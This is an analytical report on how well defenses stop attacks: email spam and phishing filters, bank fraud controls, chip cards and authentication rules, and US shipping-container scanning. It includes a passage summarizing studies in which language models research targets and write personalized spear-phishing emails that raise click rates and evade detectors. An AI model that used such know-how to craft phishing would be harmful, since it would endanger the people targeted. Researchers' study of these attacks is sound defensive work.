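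Blocklists drove spammers to send through botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and content filters drove them to vary every message slightly, as Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues explain in *Spamalytics* (2008). Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from day to day. Luo and colleagues found that over a third of phishing emails came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which providers can't block without losing much legitimate mail. Other phishing came from networks that sent almost nothing else, but those networks changed from month to month, so a fixed blocklist soon went out of date.

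### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between spammer and filter designer, whereas standard machine learning assumes that the data will not change in response to the classifier. In the game, every change a spammer makes to a message has a drawback, such as making the advertisement less persuasive. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes with the smallest drawbacks that get the message through, and to make them if a delivered message is worth more than those drawbacks. The designer can work out this strategy too, so the best filter takes into account the chance that an innocent-looking message is spam disguised in this way.

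In a hypothetical example, a filter scores every email and blocks those that score 10 or more. A spammer has 1,000 messages that score 12, and each harmless word added to a message lowers its score by one. The spammer adds three words to each message, so all 1,000 score 9 and get through. If 200 legitimate emails also score 9, five in six emails with that score are now spam. A designer who foresees this may decide to block every email that scores 9, including the 200 legitimate ones. The spammer can then add a fourth word. This can continue until a delivery is no longer worth the effort of adding another word, or until blocking lower scores would stop too much legitimate mail.

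In experiments with spam, filters built this way did much better than standard ones. But in the model, each side fully knows the other's costs and methods. A later paper, *Adversarial classification* (2018), treats the filter's designer as uncertain about what the spammer knows and wants. Real spammers don't need full knowledge, because they can open accounts with the large mail providers and see which of their test messages arrive.

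### Miss rates in tests and in use

The testing company Virus Bulletin sends live spam through competing filters every quarter. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) covers 11 products that received 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones over 16 days in May. About 11,000 of the spam emails linked to phishing or malware sites. The table shows eight of the products.

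| Product | Spam missed | Phishing and malware links missed | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 0.012% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Bitdefender | 0.018% | 0.06% | 0 |
| FortiMail | 0.050% | 0.05% | 0 |
| Coro | 0.075% | 0.16% | 0 |
| Bluepex | 0.102% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 0.615% | 0.48% | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 7.0% | 5.9% | 2 |
| Rspamd (open source) | 32% | 45% | 39 |

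Nine of the 11 products flagged none of the 1,177 legitimate emails, but a product that wrongly flags as much as 0.25% of legitimate email could also flag none in a sample that small. The results may also make the industry look better than it is, because Virus Bulletin tested half of the products privately, and those scores are unpublished.

A filter that scores well in one test may do worse in a later one. Coro's product missed 0.24% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) for December, 7.2% in the March 2026 test, and 0.075% in May. Over a longer period, filters seem to have improved. In a test by Virus Bulletin (2013), more than half of the products missed at least 10% of the emails in a phishing feed.

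Large providers claim similar rates. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* put the number blocked at around 15 billion a day. If that was 99.9% of the total, about 15 million a day got through, or one unwanted message every 100 days for each of the 1.5 billion users Google had in 2019. But Google can count only the misses it learns about, so the true number could be higher.

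Microsoft (2026) compares its filter, Defender, with competitors' products on customers' real mail. From February to April 2026, adding another company's filter to Defender increased the amount of malicious email caught by only 0.13% on average. The gain may be small because Defender missed little or because both filters missed the same messages, and Microsoft's figures do not show which.

### Phishing that reaches employees

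Virus Bulletin's largest supplier of spam, Project Honey Pot, collects it at decoy addresses that no real person uses. These addresses attract mass mailings, including mass phishing, but not emails written for a particular person. The phishing column in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well filters stop targeted attacks.

Luo and colleagues examined mail that had already arrived at thousands of companies. Over three separate months in 2020 and 2021, they counted about 808,000 phishing emails and more than 4 billion clean ones, or roughly one phishing email in 5,300. At that rate, if a company's 1,000 employees each received 100 outside emails a day, about 19 of those emails would be phishing. The filters' miss rate can't be calculated from these counts, because the number of phishing emails blocked before delivery is unknown. The phishing count includes messages that Microsoft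 had put in spam folders, but leaves out phishing that the researchers' own detectors missed.

Three quarters of these companies had another filter in front of Microsoft's, but it did not shut out the attackers who were reaching companies without one. About 75% of the phishing emails at companies without an extra filter came from internet addresses that also got phishing through to companies with one.

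The hardest emails to stop come from accounts or services that the recipient has reason to trust. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing email that arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a task-tracking service. The attacker had written the false message inside a Jira ticket, so the email passed the DKIM check and came from a reputable sender. In another case, the email probably came from a hijacked business account, and the dangerous link was inside an attached document.

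Colleagues' accounts are useful to attackers for the same reason. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) found 180 incidents in which criminals used a hijacked employee's account to send phishing emails. The emails reached 101,276 recipients in seven months, and at least 11% of the attackers took over another employee's account. Most attackers sent generic messages and did not search the hijacked mailbox for personal details, so they could have made their emails more convincing.

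A small number of targeted emails may do most of the harm. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda that personalized emails make up only 0.1% of phishing but are linked to 66% of data breaches. The contrast may be exaggerated, because Barracuda sells protection against such emails and companies may investigate a breach more thoroughly than an ordinary phishing email.

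### 28 sales from 350 million emails

In 2008, Kanich and colleagues followed spam campaigns from the sender to the customer by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They ran eight of the machines that passed orders from its controllers to the hijacked computers, and changed the links in the outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website. The botnet would have sent the emails anyway, so the experiment created no extra spam.

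The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails that the botnet tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one order per 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have totaled $2,731.88, but the researchers stopped each customer before payment, so they could not confirm that the sales would have gone through.

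Filters at the big providers blocked nearly all of this campaign's messages. Of those sent to the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through 131 in 100,000. But many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective filter, so a spammer who can reach them can stay in business even if Gmail blocks nearly everything.

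Kanich and colleagues saw only about 1.5% of the botnet's activity. If the rest performed the same way, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously at the same rate. Because the campaign kept running, they inferred that it was profitable, but the margin was probably thin. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails, while a spammer who kept half of each $98 sale would break even only if sending cost about $4 per million. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They also warned against applying these numbers to other campaigns.

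Better filters can hurt a spam business like this without being near-perfect. If filters everywhere let through half as many of its emails, sales would roughly halve and the break-even cost would fall to $2 per million emails. Some campaigns would stop, but a spammer with a nearly free botnet might send twice as many emails.

### Why 100 million misses a day are acceptable

If spammers send 100 billion messages a day and filters stop 99.9% of them, 100 million get through. With 4 billion email users, each person receives one of these messages every 40 days on average, and most people delete it in a few seconds.

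Stopping the rest could easily do more harm than good. If those users also receive 100 billion legitimate emails a day, a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% more of them would hide 100 million wanted messages to remove at most 100 million unwanted ones. Some of the hidden messages would be job offers or medical results. Virus Bulletin's scoring reflects this by weighting false alarms five times as heavily as missed spam.

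At the same 99.9% stop rate, about eight of 8,000 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe would succeed. Even the best product in the May test had a miss rate about 100 times too high to meet the 1% target.

Most phishing emails that get delivered still fail, but one success may be enough to let an intruder into a company. If each delivered email independently has a 10% chance of getting a click, seven emails give the attacker about a 52% chance of at least one click.

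### Phishing written by AI

AI now writes more than half of spam, according to a 2025 study described by Columbia Engineering. The lead author, Hao, said that attackers were mainly using AI to remove typing and grammar errors and had not changed their strategies.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people click on AI-written phishing by dividing 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person helped the AI. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could be anywhere from 35% to 72%. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*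 (2024), reports that about 40% of the people in both AI groups said personalization made them trust the email more.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with about 7,700 recipients, during phishing training at a university. Their software started with only an email address, searched the web for the person and wrote a tailored message, using AI models that ran on the researchers' own computers. These personalized AI emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.9% for generic emails and 24.2% for emails that people had personalized by hand. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or an AI had written them, so the AI emails' gain came from personalization. The two experiments had different results on whether AI matches skilled humans. The larger one is better evidence about ordinary employees, but the researchers deliberately used a simple method and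 regard their result as a lower bound.

The AI emails cost about $0.03 each. If a filter missed 0.1% of them and 10% of the people who received one clicked, each click would cost the attacker about $300. If personalization raised the miss rate to 5%, each click would cost about $6. The attacker's cost therefore depends heavily on the filter's miss rate against personalized mail, which neither experiment measured.

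In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Gmail's spam filter made 38 errors on 1,200 emails, 68 after an AI model rephrased the phishing emails, and 144 when the model had a few examples to follow. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors, and nine of the ten did worse on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. The best detector scored 0.78 on human-written emails and 0.53 on AI-written ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One reason is that persuasive language is a useful warning sign in human-written mail, but AI makes harmless emails sound persuasive too.

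These detectors mostly judged the text, and the researchers did not retrain them on the new emails. A working filter also weighs the sender's history and the link, which stay the same when the email is reworded. That may be why Virus Bulletin's results show no collapse in detection. Between its June 2025 and May 2026 tests, the share of phishing that FortiMail missed rose from 0.03% to 0.05%, and Bitdefender's rose from 0.001% to 0.06%. But Bitdefender's 2026 figure represents only seven emails, and the two tests used different mail. So far, AI seems to have done little to help bulk phishing get past commercial filters. Its effect on targeted phishing could be larger without showing up in these tests.

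### Why email is unusually easy to defend

Email providers can examine every incoming message because all of them pass through their servers, whereas a port may open only a few of its containers. Spammers also have to send huge numbers of messages to make money, which gives the filter many examples. The first recipients to report a campaign help protect everyone who would have received it later.

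Central control lets email providers respond quickly. When Google updates its filter, every Gmail user has the new version at once, without installing anything. Unlike an airport that has let a bomb onto an aircraft, providers can also correct a miss afterward, by removing the delivered message from inboxes. Users can recover wrongly flagged email from the spam folder.

Targeted phishing removes most of these advantages. An email written for one accounts clerk has no earlier recipients to report it, and it may resemble nothing the filter has seen before. Deleting the email later does not recover the money if the clerk has already paid a false invoice.

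## Payment fraud losses that banks tolerate

When an accounts clerk is about to pay a false invoice, the bank is the last defense against the fraud. Banks in the United Kingdom stop about 70% of one kind of payment fraud, measured by value, but publish no such figure for the kind that includes false invoices. Their losses from card fraud have stayed between £520 million and £680 million a year since 2016. Banks could stop more card fraud, but beyond some point they would lose more by turning away honest customers than they would save.

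### Two kinds of fraud

In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details or by getting into somebody's bank account. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, for example with a false invoice, a fake investment or a call from someone posing as the police. Phishing can lead to either kind, since criminals can use an email to steal a password or to request a payment.

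UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the British figures for 2025. Total losses were £1.28 billion, in just over 4 million cases.

| | Unauthorised fraud | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | £703.4 million | £576.4 million |
| Change since 2024 | down 5% | up 19% |
| Cases | 3,814,128 | 248,070 |
| Average loss per case | £184 | £2,324 |
| Prevented | £1.68 billion | no figure |

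Each case is one card or account, so a person who has two cards stolen counts as two cases. The count excludes victims who never tell their bank.

### What the 70% measures

UK Finance says that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud. This figure is the amount prevented divided by the sum of the amounts prevented and lost, or 1,681 / (1,681 + 703). Fraud counts as prevented if the bank stopped it "without a loss occurring". Money that a bank recovers afterward still counts as a loss.

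The figure is the share of attempted fraud, by value, that banks stopped. These data are not enough to calculate the share by number of attempts, because UK Finance counts a case only when somebody loses money. If the stopped attempts were on average twice as large as the successful ones, banks stopped only 54% of attempts.

The total for prevented fraud is also less certain than the total for losses. If a thief tries to spend £500 on a stolen card, fails and tries again, the two attempts may add £1,000 to the prevented total. A bank may also count a genuine payment as prevented fraud if it blocks the payment and the customer never complains. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, wants social media and telecoms companies to pay more toward fighting fraud, so it has a reason to present the banks' own efforts favorably.

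Banks stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, up from 61% in 2016, though this measure may be of limited use. For cheques, the 2025 figure was 96%.

UK Finance does not explain why the 70% excludes APP fraud, but banks cannot easily tell when they have stopped a scam. If a bank suspects that somebody has stolen a card, it can ask the cardholder whether the payment is genuine. A scam victim did order the payment, and may insist that nothing is wrong. If a customer cancels a payment after seeing a warning, the bank may have prevented a fraud, or the customer may have decided against a legitimate purchase.

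Banks stop some authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when a customer seems to be under a criminal's influence, and UK Finance credits the scheme with saving £58.8 million in 2025. Banks' combined stop rate for unauthorised and APP fraud would have been 57% if they had stopped no APP fraud, so the true rate is probably higher.

### Fraud as a share of spending

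Banks and regulators usually report fraud in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of spending. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus three neighbors. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* covers debit cards from larger American banks. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024* covers Australian cards, and Mammoth Times (2026) reports a worldwide estimate from an industry newsletter.

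| Payments | Year | Fraud in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers, EEA | 2024 | 0.1 |
| Cards, EEA | 2024 | 3.3 |
| Cards, UK | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Cards, worldwide | 2024 | 6.4 |
| Cards, Australia | 2024 | 7.9 |
| Debit cards, larger US banks | 2023 | 17.6 |

The Nilson Report (2025), the newsletter behind the worldwide estimate, put total card volume in 2024 at $51.9 trillion, so losses of 6.4 basis points come to about $33 billion. Credit transfers have the lowest rate in the table mainly because they move so much money. European criminals still took €2.5 billion through transfers in 2024, nearly twice the €1.3 billion they took through cards.

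A bank can miss 30% of attempted fraud and still lose only hundredths of a percent of spending, because attempted fraud is such a small share of spending. Of every £1,000 spent on British cards in 2025, criminals tried to take about £1.85. Banks stopped £1.28 of that, and the criminals got 57p. Even if banks had stopped none of those attempts, more than 99.8% of card spending would have been honest. The loss rate therefore makes the defense look better than it is, as overall accuracy did for the polygraph. It is still the right figure for a bank deciding whether cards are profitable.

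### Choosing which payments to stop

A bank typically scores each payment with a statistical model trained on past payments that turned out to be genuine or fraudulent. The model uses details such as the amount, the shop, the device, the time of day and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. Some models also use how a person types or moves around the banking app, since a thief with the right password may still behave differently from the account's owner. The model estimates the probability, p, that the payment is fraudulent. The bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks for more proof.

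Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and C the cost of declining a genuine one. C includes the lost fee, the call to the helpline and the chance that an annoyed customer switches to another bank's card. On average, declining a payment saves p × L and costs (1 − p) × C, so it is worth declining when p is above C / (C + L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank handles a million online payments of £130 each, 1,000 of them fraudulent. If L is £130 and C is £10, the best threshold is 10/140, or about 7%. The model sorts the payments into four groups.

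| Probability of fraud | Payments | Fraudulent | Fraud prevented by declining all | Cost of declining genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | £65,000 | £5,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | £26,000 | £18,000 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 200 | £26,000 | £98,000 |
| 0.01% | 987,000 | 100 | £13,000 | £9.9 million |

The bank does best by declining the first two groups. This stops 70% of the fraud and leaves the bank with losses of £39,000, or 3 basis points of what customers spend. Its false-alarm rate is only 0.23%, but about three quarters of the payments it declines are genuine. Also declining the third group would save another £26,000 but cost £98,000, so the bank lets the 200 frauds in that group through.

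If the bank could instead text the customer a passcode that always stopped the thief, and doing so cost only £2 in trouble and abandoned purchases, the threshold would fall to 1.5%. Checking the third group would then be worthwhile, and the stop rate would rise to 90%.

The best threshold also depends on who pays for the fraud. According to the Federal Reserve, the banks that issued the debit cards bore 28% of fraud losses in 2023, merchants bore 50% and cardholders bore the rest. If the bank in the example bore 28% of each loss and considered only that share, L would be about £37 and the threshold would be 21%. The bank would then approve the second group, and the stop rate would drop to 50%.

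Banks spend heavily on fraud prevention. It made up about a fifth of the debit card costs of the largest American issuers in 2023, and it cost the issuer more than a cent on almost nine in ten payments. The average debit payment was about $46, and fraud cost all parties combined roughly 8 cents per payment. No bank in these data reports how many genuine customers it turned away, so outsiders cannot check whether any bank has found its best threshold for blocking payments.

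British card fraud losses look like those of an industry that holds fraud at a tolerable level. They were £618 million in 2016 and £595 million in 2025, and fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. Criminals adapted to tighter controls by taking smaller amounts from more people. The number of cases doubled over those years, and the average loss per case fell from £339 to £158.

### Chip cards

A card's magnetic stripe carries the same data at every payment, so a criminal who copies the stripe has a working card. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copied data useless. UK Finance credits chips for a fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008. Losses from this fraud fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, partly because chips spread to the countries where criminals used to use the copied cards.

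The United States switched to chip cards much later. From October 2015, card networks made most shops without chip terminals liable for fraud with counterfeit copies of chip cards. Under 5% of in-person debit payments used chips that year, rising to nearly 90% by 2022. Visa reported 70% fewer cases of counterfeit fraud in September 2017 than in December 2015, according to SecurityWeek.

The improvement did not last on every network. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City calculated counterfeit fraud as a share of in-person debit spending. On the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, this share fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. In France and Australia, it was about 0.1 basis points.

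One likely reason is that American cards still had a magnetic stripe. Criminals hid card readers in cash machines and fuel pumps, copied the stripes, and put the data on cards with deliberately damaged chips. When a terminal could not read the chip, it accepted the stripe. Many American cards also worked without a PIN, so the chip did little to stop someone who had stolen the card. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on the same networks rose from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points between 2015 and 2021.

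Online shops cannot read a card's chip, so chips gave criminals a reason to move online. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, notes that rates of remote fraud, which is mostly online, jumped in many countries right after chips arrived in the 2000s. The United States had no such jump. On the three big networks, remote fraud rose from 14.3 basis points of remote spending in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, and then by less than 2 basis points over the next two years.

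Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online, because they could still counterfeit cards, and that American shops and banks already had good tools against online fraud. But the Federal Reserve describes a shift from in-person to remote fraud. Remote fraud made up 54% of debit card fraud losses in 2023. Some of that shift would have happened without chips. Remote payments grew from a tenth of debit payments in 2009 to a third in 2023, so remote fraud may have grown because more people were shopping remotely. A rise in the rate of remote fraud is therefore better evidence of displacement than a rise in the total.

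### Two proofs of identity

European law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. Customers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. Banks and other payment companies had largely implemented the rules by the end of 2020. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* reports that remote card fraud then fell by 12% in a year. All card fraud fell from 3.6 to 2.8 basis points, the lowest level since records began in 2008. Vixio's *SCA Success As ECB Reports Lowest Card Fraud Since Records Began* gives the 2008 figure as 4.8 basis points.

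The rules did not cause all of that. Payments to shops outside the Single Euro Payments Area, where authentication was often not required, are a rough comparison. Fraud on those payments rose by 6% while spending rose by 22%, so the fraud rate fell by about 13%. On cross-border payments within the area, fraud fell by 16% while spending rose by 25%, so the rate fell by about a third. The difference between the two falls is a fairer estimate of the rules' effect, though the pandemic disrupted travel and shopping in both years.

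Fraud remains concentrated where the rules do not apply. In 2024, the fraud rate on European cards was about 17 times higher for payments outside the EEA than for domestic ones. The pattern is similar for Australian cards, which had a fraud rate of 121 basis points on overseas online payments, about 15 times the average for all payments on those cards.

The more worrying displacement is from stealing credentials to manipulating people. A second proof of identity is little help if the real customer supplies it. EBA (2025) warns that criminals now get legitimate users to authenticate fraudulent payments, and UK Finance reports that they talk customers into reading out passcodes. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent European transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose by 24%, which implies that manipulation grew by about 40% while other transfer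 fraud shrank by about 8%. The timing is consistent with stronger authentication pushing criminals toward manipulation, but scams spread through social media might have grown just as fast under the old rules.

### Making banks pay for scams

European customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024. The formula for the best threshold implies that a bank bearing so little of the loss has little reason to annoy customers by questioning their payments. In October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator tried to change this by requiring banks to refund most victims of APP fraud. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities that send up to £85,000 to another British account and claim within 13 months.

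UK Finance reports the regulator's finding that victims got back 89% of the losses covered by the rules in the first 15 months. Across all APP fraud, including the cases the rules leave out, the share of losses that victims got back rose from 56% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, the first full year of the rules. Losses on payments sent abroad, which the rules do not cover, rose by 40%, and the number of fraudulent payments abroad doubled. Those losses had already nearly doubled in 2024, when the rules were in force for only the last three months, so the 2025 rise is weak evidence that the rules displaced fraud abroad. More than four fifths of the overall increase in 2025 came through Faster Payments, the main domestic system that the rules cover.

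The type of scam mattered more than the destination. Losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank fell by 18%, while losses to fake investments rose by 40%. British banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, which can expose a criminal pretending to be the customer's solicitor. The check doesn't help when the victim knows the recipient's name and believes in the investment. Investment scams also tend to start with small payments that look normal.

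These totals do not show whether the rules made banks more careful. Victims of investment fraud may take years to realize they were defrauded, so some losses recorded in 2025 began before the rules. The promise of a refund may also have led more victims to report. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection and co-sponsored UK Finance's report, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but only 7% more successful ones. If those institutions are typical, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third, which is what the rules were meant to achieve. A published count of prevented APP fraud would be a much better test.

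### Whether banks could stop more

Fraud rates may reflect how much protection defenders choose to pay for rather than how much they could achieve, and the American figures support this objection. Counterfeit fraud on the biggest American debit networks was about 90 times as common as in France, though both countries had chips. In 2023, networks that traditionally ask for a PIN had a fraud rate of 6.7 basis points, compared with 17.9 on the others. American banks and shops could have stopped using magnetic stripes and asked for PINs everywhere, as much of the world had done, but they judged these changes too inconvenient or left others to bear the losses.

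How much fraud a bank stops depends on how well its model distinguishes fraud from genuine payments, as well as on what the bank is willing to pay. If fraud became more harmful, the bank in the invented example could immediately raise its stop rate from 70% to 90% by declining 1.2% of genuine payments. But the model cannot distinguish the last 100 frauds from ordinary shopping. If each missed fraud cost £1 million, the best threshold for declining a payment would be a 1 in 100,000 chance of fraud, and the bank would have to decline every payment in the table.

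A better model or a second check could catch some of the frauds that banks still miss, and a defender facing catastrophic losses would presumably buy both. How far that would lower the miss rate is unknown, because no bank has had a reason to find out. Experience in Europe and Britain suggests that more spending alone would not be enough, since criminals responded to each improvement by looking for a payment that the new check did not cover or a customer who would help them pass it.

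## How many shipping containers are inspected

US customs officers take X-ray or gamma-ray images of only about 2% of the shipping containers that arrive by sea, whereas banks can score every card payment and email filters can check every message. A 2007 law still requires every US-bound container to be scanned before it leaves a foreign port, but the government has never come close to doing this. A later plan to scan every vehicle entering the country by land is years behind schedule.

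### Screening, scanning and searching

Screening a container means checking its documents for signs of risk. Scanning means using a machine to detect radiation or image the contents. In a physical search, officers open the container and look through the goods. People call all three "inspection", which causes confusion. In 2004, Senator John Kerry said repeatedly that 95% of containers went uninspected. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) called this a myth because it reviewed data on every container, according to FreightWaves' *CBP says it reviews data on all incoming containers*. Kerry seems to have been counting scans, while CBP was counting document checks.

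GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes how CBP selects and inspects containers. Importers and carriers must generally send CBP details of the cargo at least 24 hours before a ship is loaded. Software compares these details with law enforcement and intelligence records, and staff use the results to pick out high-risk containers. CBP works with officials at 61 foreign ports, who can scan or search a suspicious container before it sails. If they refuse to search it, CBP can forbid the ship to load it. Otherwise, officers can examine the container when it reaches the United States.

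CBP's policy is to scan every container for radiation, so radiation scanning, like document screening, should cover 100%. The 2% figure for imaging is for fiscal year 2024 and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). Officers usually open a container only if its image looks wrong, so they probably search less than 2% by hand.

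Radiation scans are quick but easier to defeat. *The 100 Percent Solution* (Caldwell, 2016) explains that radiation monitors cannot detect nuclear material shielded by dense material such as lead. An X-ray image shows the dense object but not whether it is radioactive, so officers need both types of scan. A well-shielded weapon could pass the radiation monitor and face no further check unless CBP had selected its container for one.

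The share of containers that are imaged has fallen. *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, a report by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, put it at about 5% of roughly 12 million containers a year in 2016. Better targeting could explain the fall, but so could a failure to keep up with trade.

### Coverage times detection

A port that scans 5% of containers at random and catches 90% of the weapons it scans stops only 4.5% of attempts, because the share stopped is the share scanned multiplied by the detection rate. A scanner that catches 99% would raise this to 4.95%, while scanning twice as many containers would raise it to 9%.

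Officers can stop many more attempts with the same number of scans if they know which containers to scan. If the 5% they choose includes half of all the dangerous containers, they stop 45% of attempts, ten times as many as with random choice. But an attacker who learns what officers look for can make a container seem ordinary. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the same scanner throughout.

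| How officers choose containers | Chance of examining the attacker's | Stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 4.5% |
| By risk, and the attacker looks suspicious | 50% | 45% |
| By risk, and the attacker looks ordinary | 5% | 4.5% |
| By risk, and the attacker looks safer than most | 1% | 0.9% |
| They examine every container | 100% | 90% |

Attackers could exploit a CBP program in which companies agree to security standards in return for fewer examinations. Its members accounted for over 51% of imports by value in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. CBP visits members to check their security, but normally repeats the visit only every four years. An attacker could join through a respectable company or hide something in a member's container without the company knowing.

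An attacker can also send harmless containers first to learn which kinds officers leave alone. Random checks limit what the attacker can learn this way. If officers used a fifth of their scans on containers chosen at random, even a container that didn't look suspicious would have a 1% chance of being scanned. But officers would then have fewer scans left for the most suspicious containers.

Inspecting few containers may still deter some people. A drug smuggler can treat the loss of one container in twenty as a business expense, but a group with a single nuclear weapon would lose its only weapon if it were caught. Even so, that group would have more than a 95% chance of getting past random checks.

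Scanning every container would not by itself make the defense near-perfect. Even with only one attempt a year, meeting the 1% target would require a scanner that misses at most one weapon in 100.

### The case for scanning everything

Supporters of universal scanning distrust targeting because it starts with what importers and carriers declare. In 2012, Security Magazine's *U.S.-Bound Cargo Screening Delayed Until 2014* reported that advocates wanted every container checked before it sailed and that some shipments got only a cursory paperwork review. At a 2016 congressional hearing on nuclear smuggling, Representative Duncan Hunter said of Islamic extremists, "If they succeed even once, the consequences would be catastrophic."

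Carriers send CBP both a cargo list and a plan showing where each container sits on the ship. The plan can reveal a container that is missing from the list, and Coast Guard staff told GAO that they often find such containers. But a carrier that receives a sealed container usually knows only what the shipper says is inside, so these records are little help in detecting a false description of the contents.

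Nobody has published a measurement of what share of dangerous containers the targeting system picks out. GAO found in 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed how well its approach to securing ships and cargo works. The real share could be much higher or much lower than the 50% in the example.

### The mandate to scan abroad

In October 2006, Congress ordered the department to test scanning at foreign ports, and in August 2007, before the trial had produced results, Congress made scanning compulsory. Under the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, no container loaded on a ship abroad may enter the United States unless it has been scanned at a foreign port with both imaging and radiation equipment. The deadline was July 1, 2012.

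The same law lets the department postpone the deadline by two years at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. It must certify that at least two of six conditions hold:

- suitable scanners are not available to buy;
- the scanners raise too many false alarms;
- foreign ports cannot install or operate them, for example because of their layout;
- the scanners do not work with existing systems;
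- scanning would significantly slow trade;
- the scanners do not adequately alert staff to suspicious cargo automatically.

The trial covered six foreign ports, and the larger ones handled the vast majority of the traffic. Caldwell reports that the larger ports scanned only 3% to 5% of their US-bound containers with both kinds of equipment, while the smaller ones scanned 76% to 84%.

Big ports struggle to scan containers partly because of transshipment, in which cranes move containers from one ship to another. These containers never pass through the port's gate, where a scanner could check them on arrival. Port staff would have to take each one to a scanner elsewhere in the terminal, store it and bring it back.

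On May 2, 2012, Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, wrote to Congress that the department would postpone the deadline for scanning every container. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, her letter cited harm to trade and the lack of space at foreign ports. Few in Congress objected. A congressional report on the department's 2010 budget had already acknowledged that the goal was not feasible, at least for now.

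Napolitano's successor, Jeh Johnson, postponed it again in 2014. He wrote in a letter that full compliance, even in the long term, was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and not the best use of taxpayers' money. In 2016, he announced a third extension but told Congress he had committed the department to working toward the requirement. The department also asked companies and others for ideas for meeting it.

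The full-scanning requirement was still in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title in April 2026, almost 14 years after the first deadline. Officers imaged only 2% of sea containers in 2024, so the government is not meeting the requirement.

### Costs and objections

In 2009, the Government Accountability Office found that Customs and Border Protection had not fully estimated the cost of the mandate to scan all U.S.-bound containers or analyzed whether the benefits would justify that cost. The Congressional Budget Office later compared the mandate's cost, in 2015 dollars, with the costs of several cheaper options.

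| Option | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Image about 5% of containers, as in 2016 | $1.3 billion |
| Image about 10% at US ports | $1–2 billion more |
| Image all containers at US ports | $4–8 billion more |
| Scan all containers at the 121 busiest foreign ports | $12–22 billion |
| Scan all containers at all 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion |

The cheaper way to meet the mandate would cost $80 to $150 per container and require shippers to send the remaining 3% of containers through one of the 121 ports. CBO did not assume the government would pay, since the government could charge shippers a fee.

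Imaging every container at American ports would cost much less than doing so abroad and need no foreign permission. It would work about as well against drugs or a weapon meant for an inland city. But CBO warned that attackers could set off a nuclear weapon in an American port before anyone scanned it, which is the main argument for scanning abroad.

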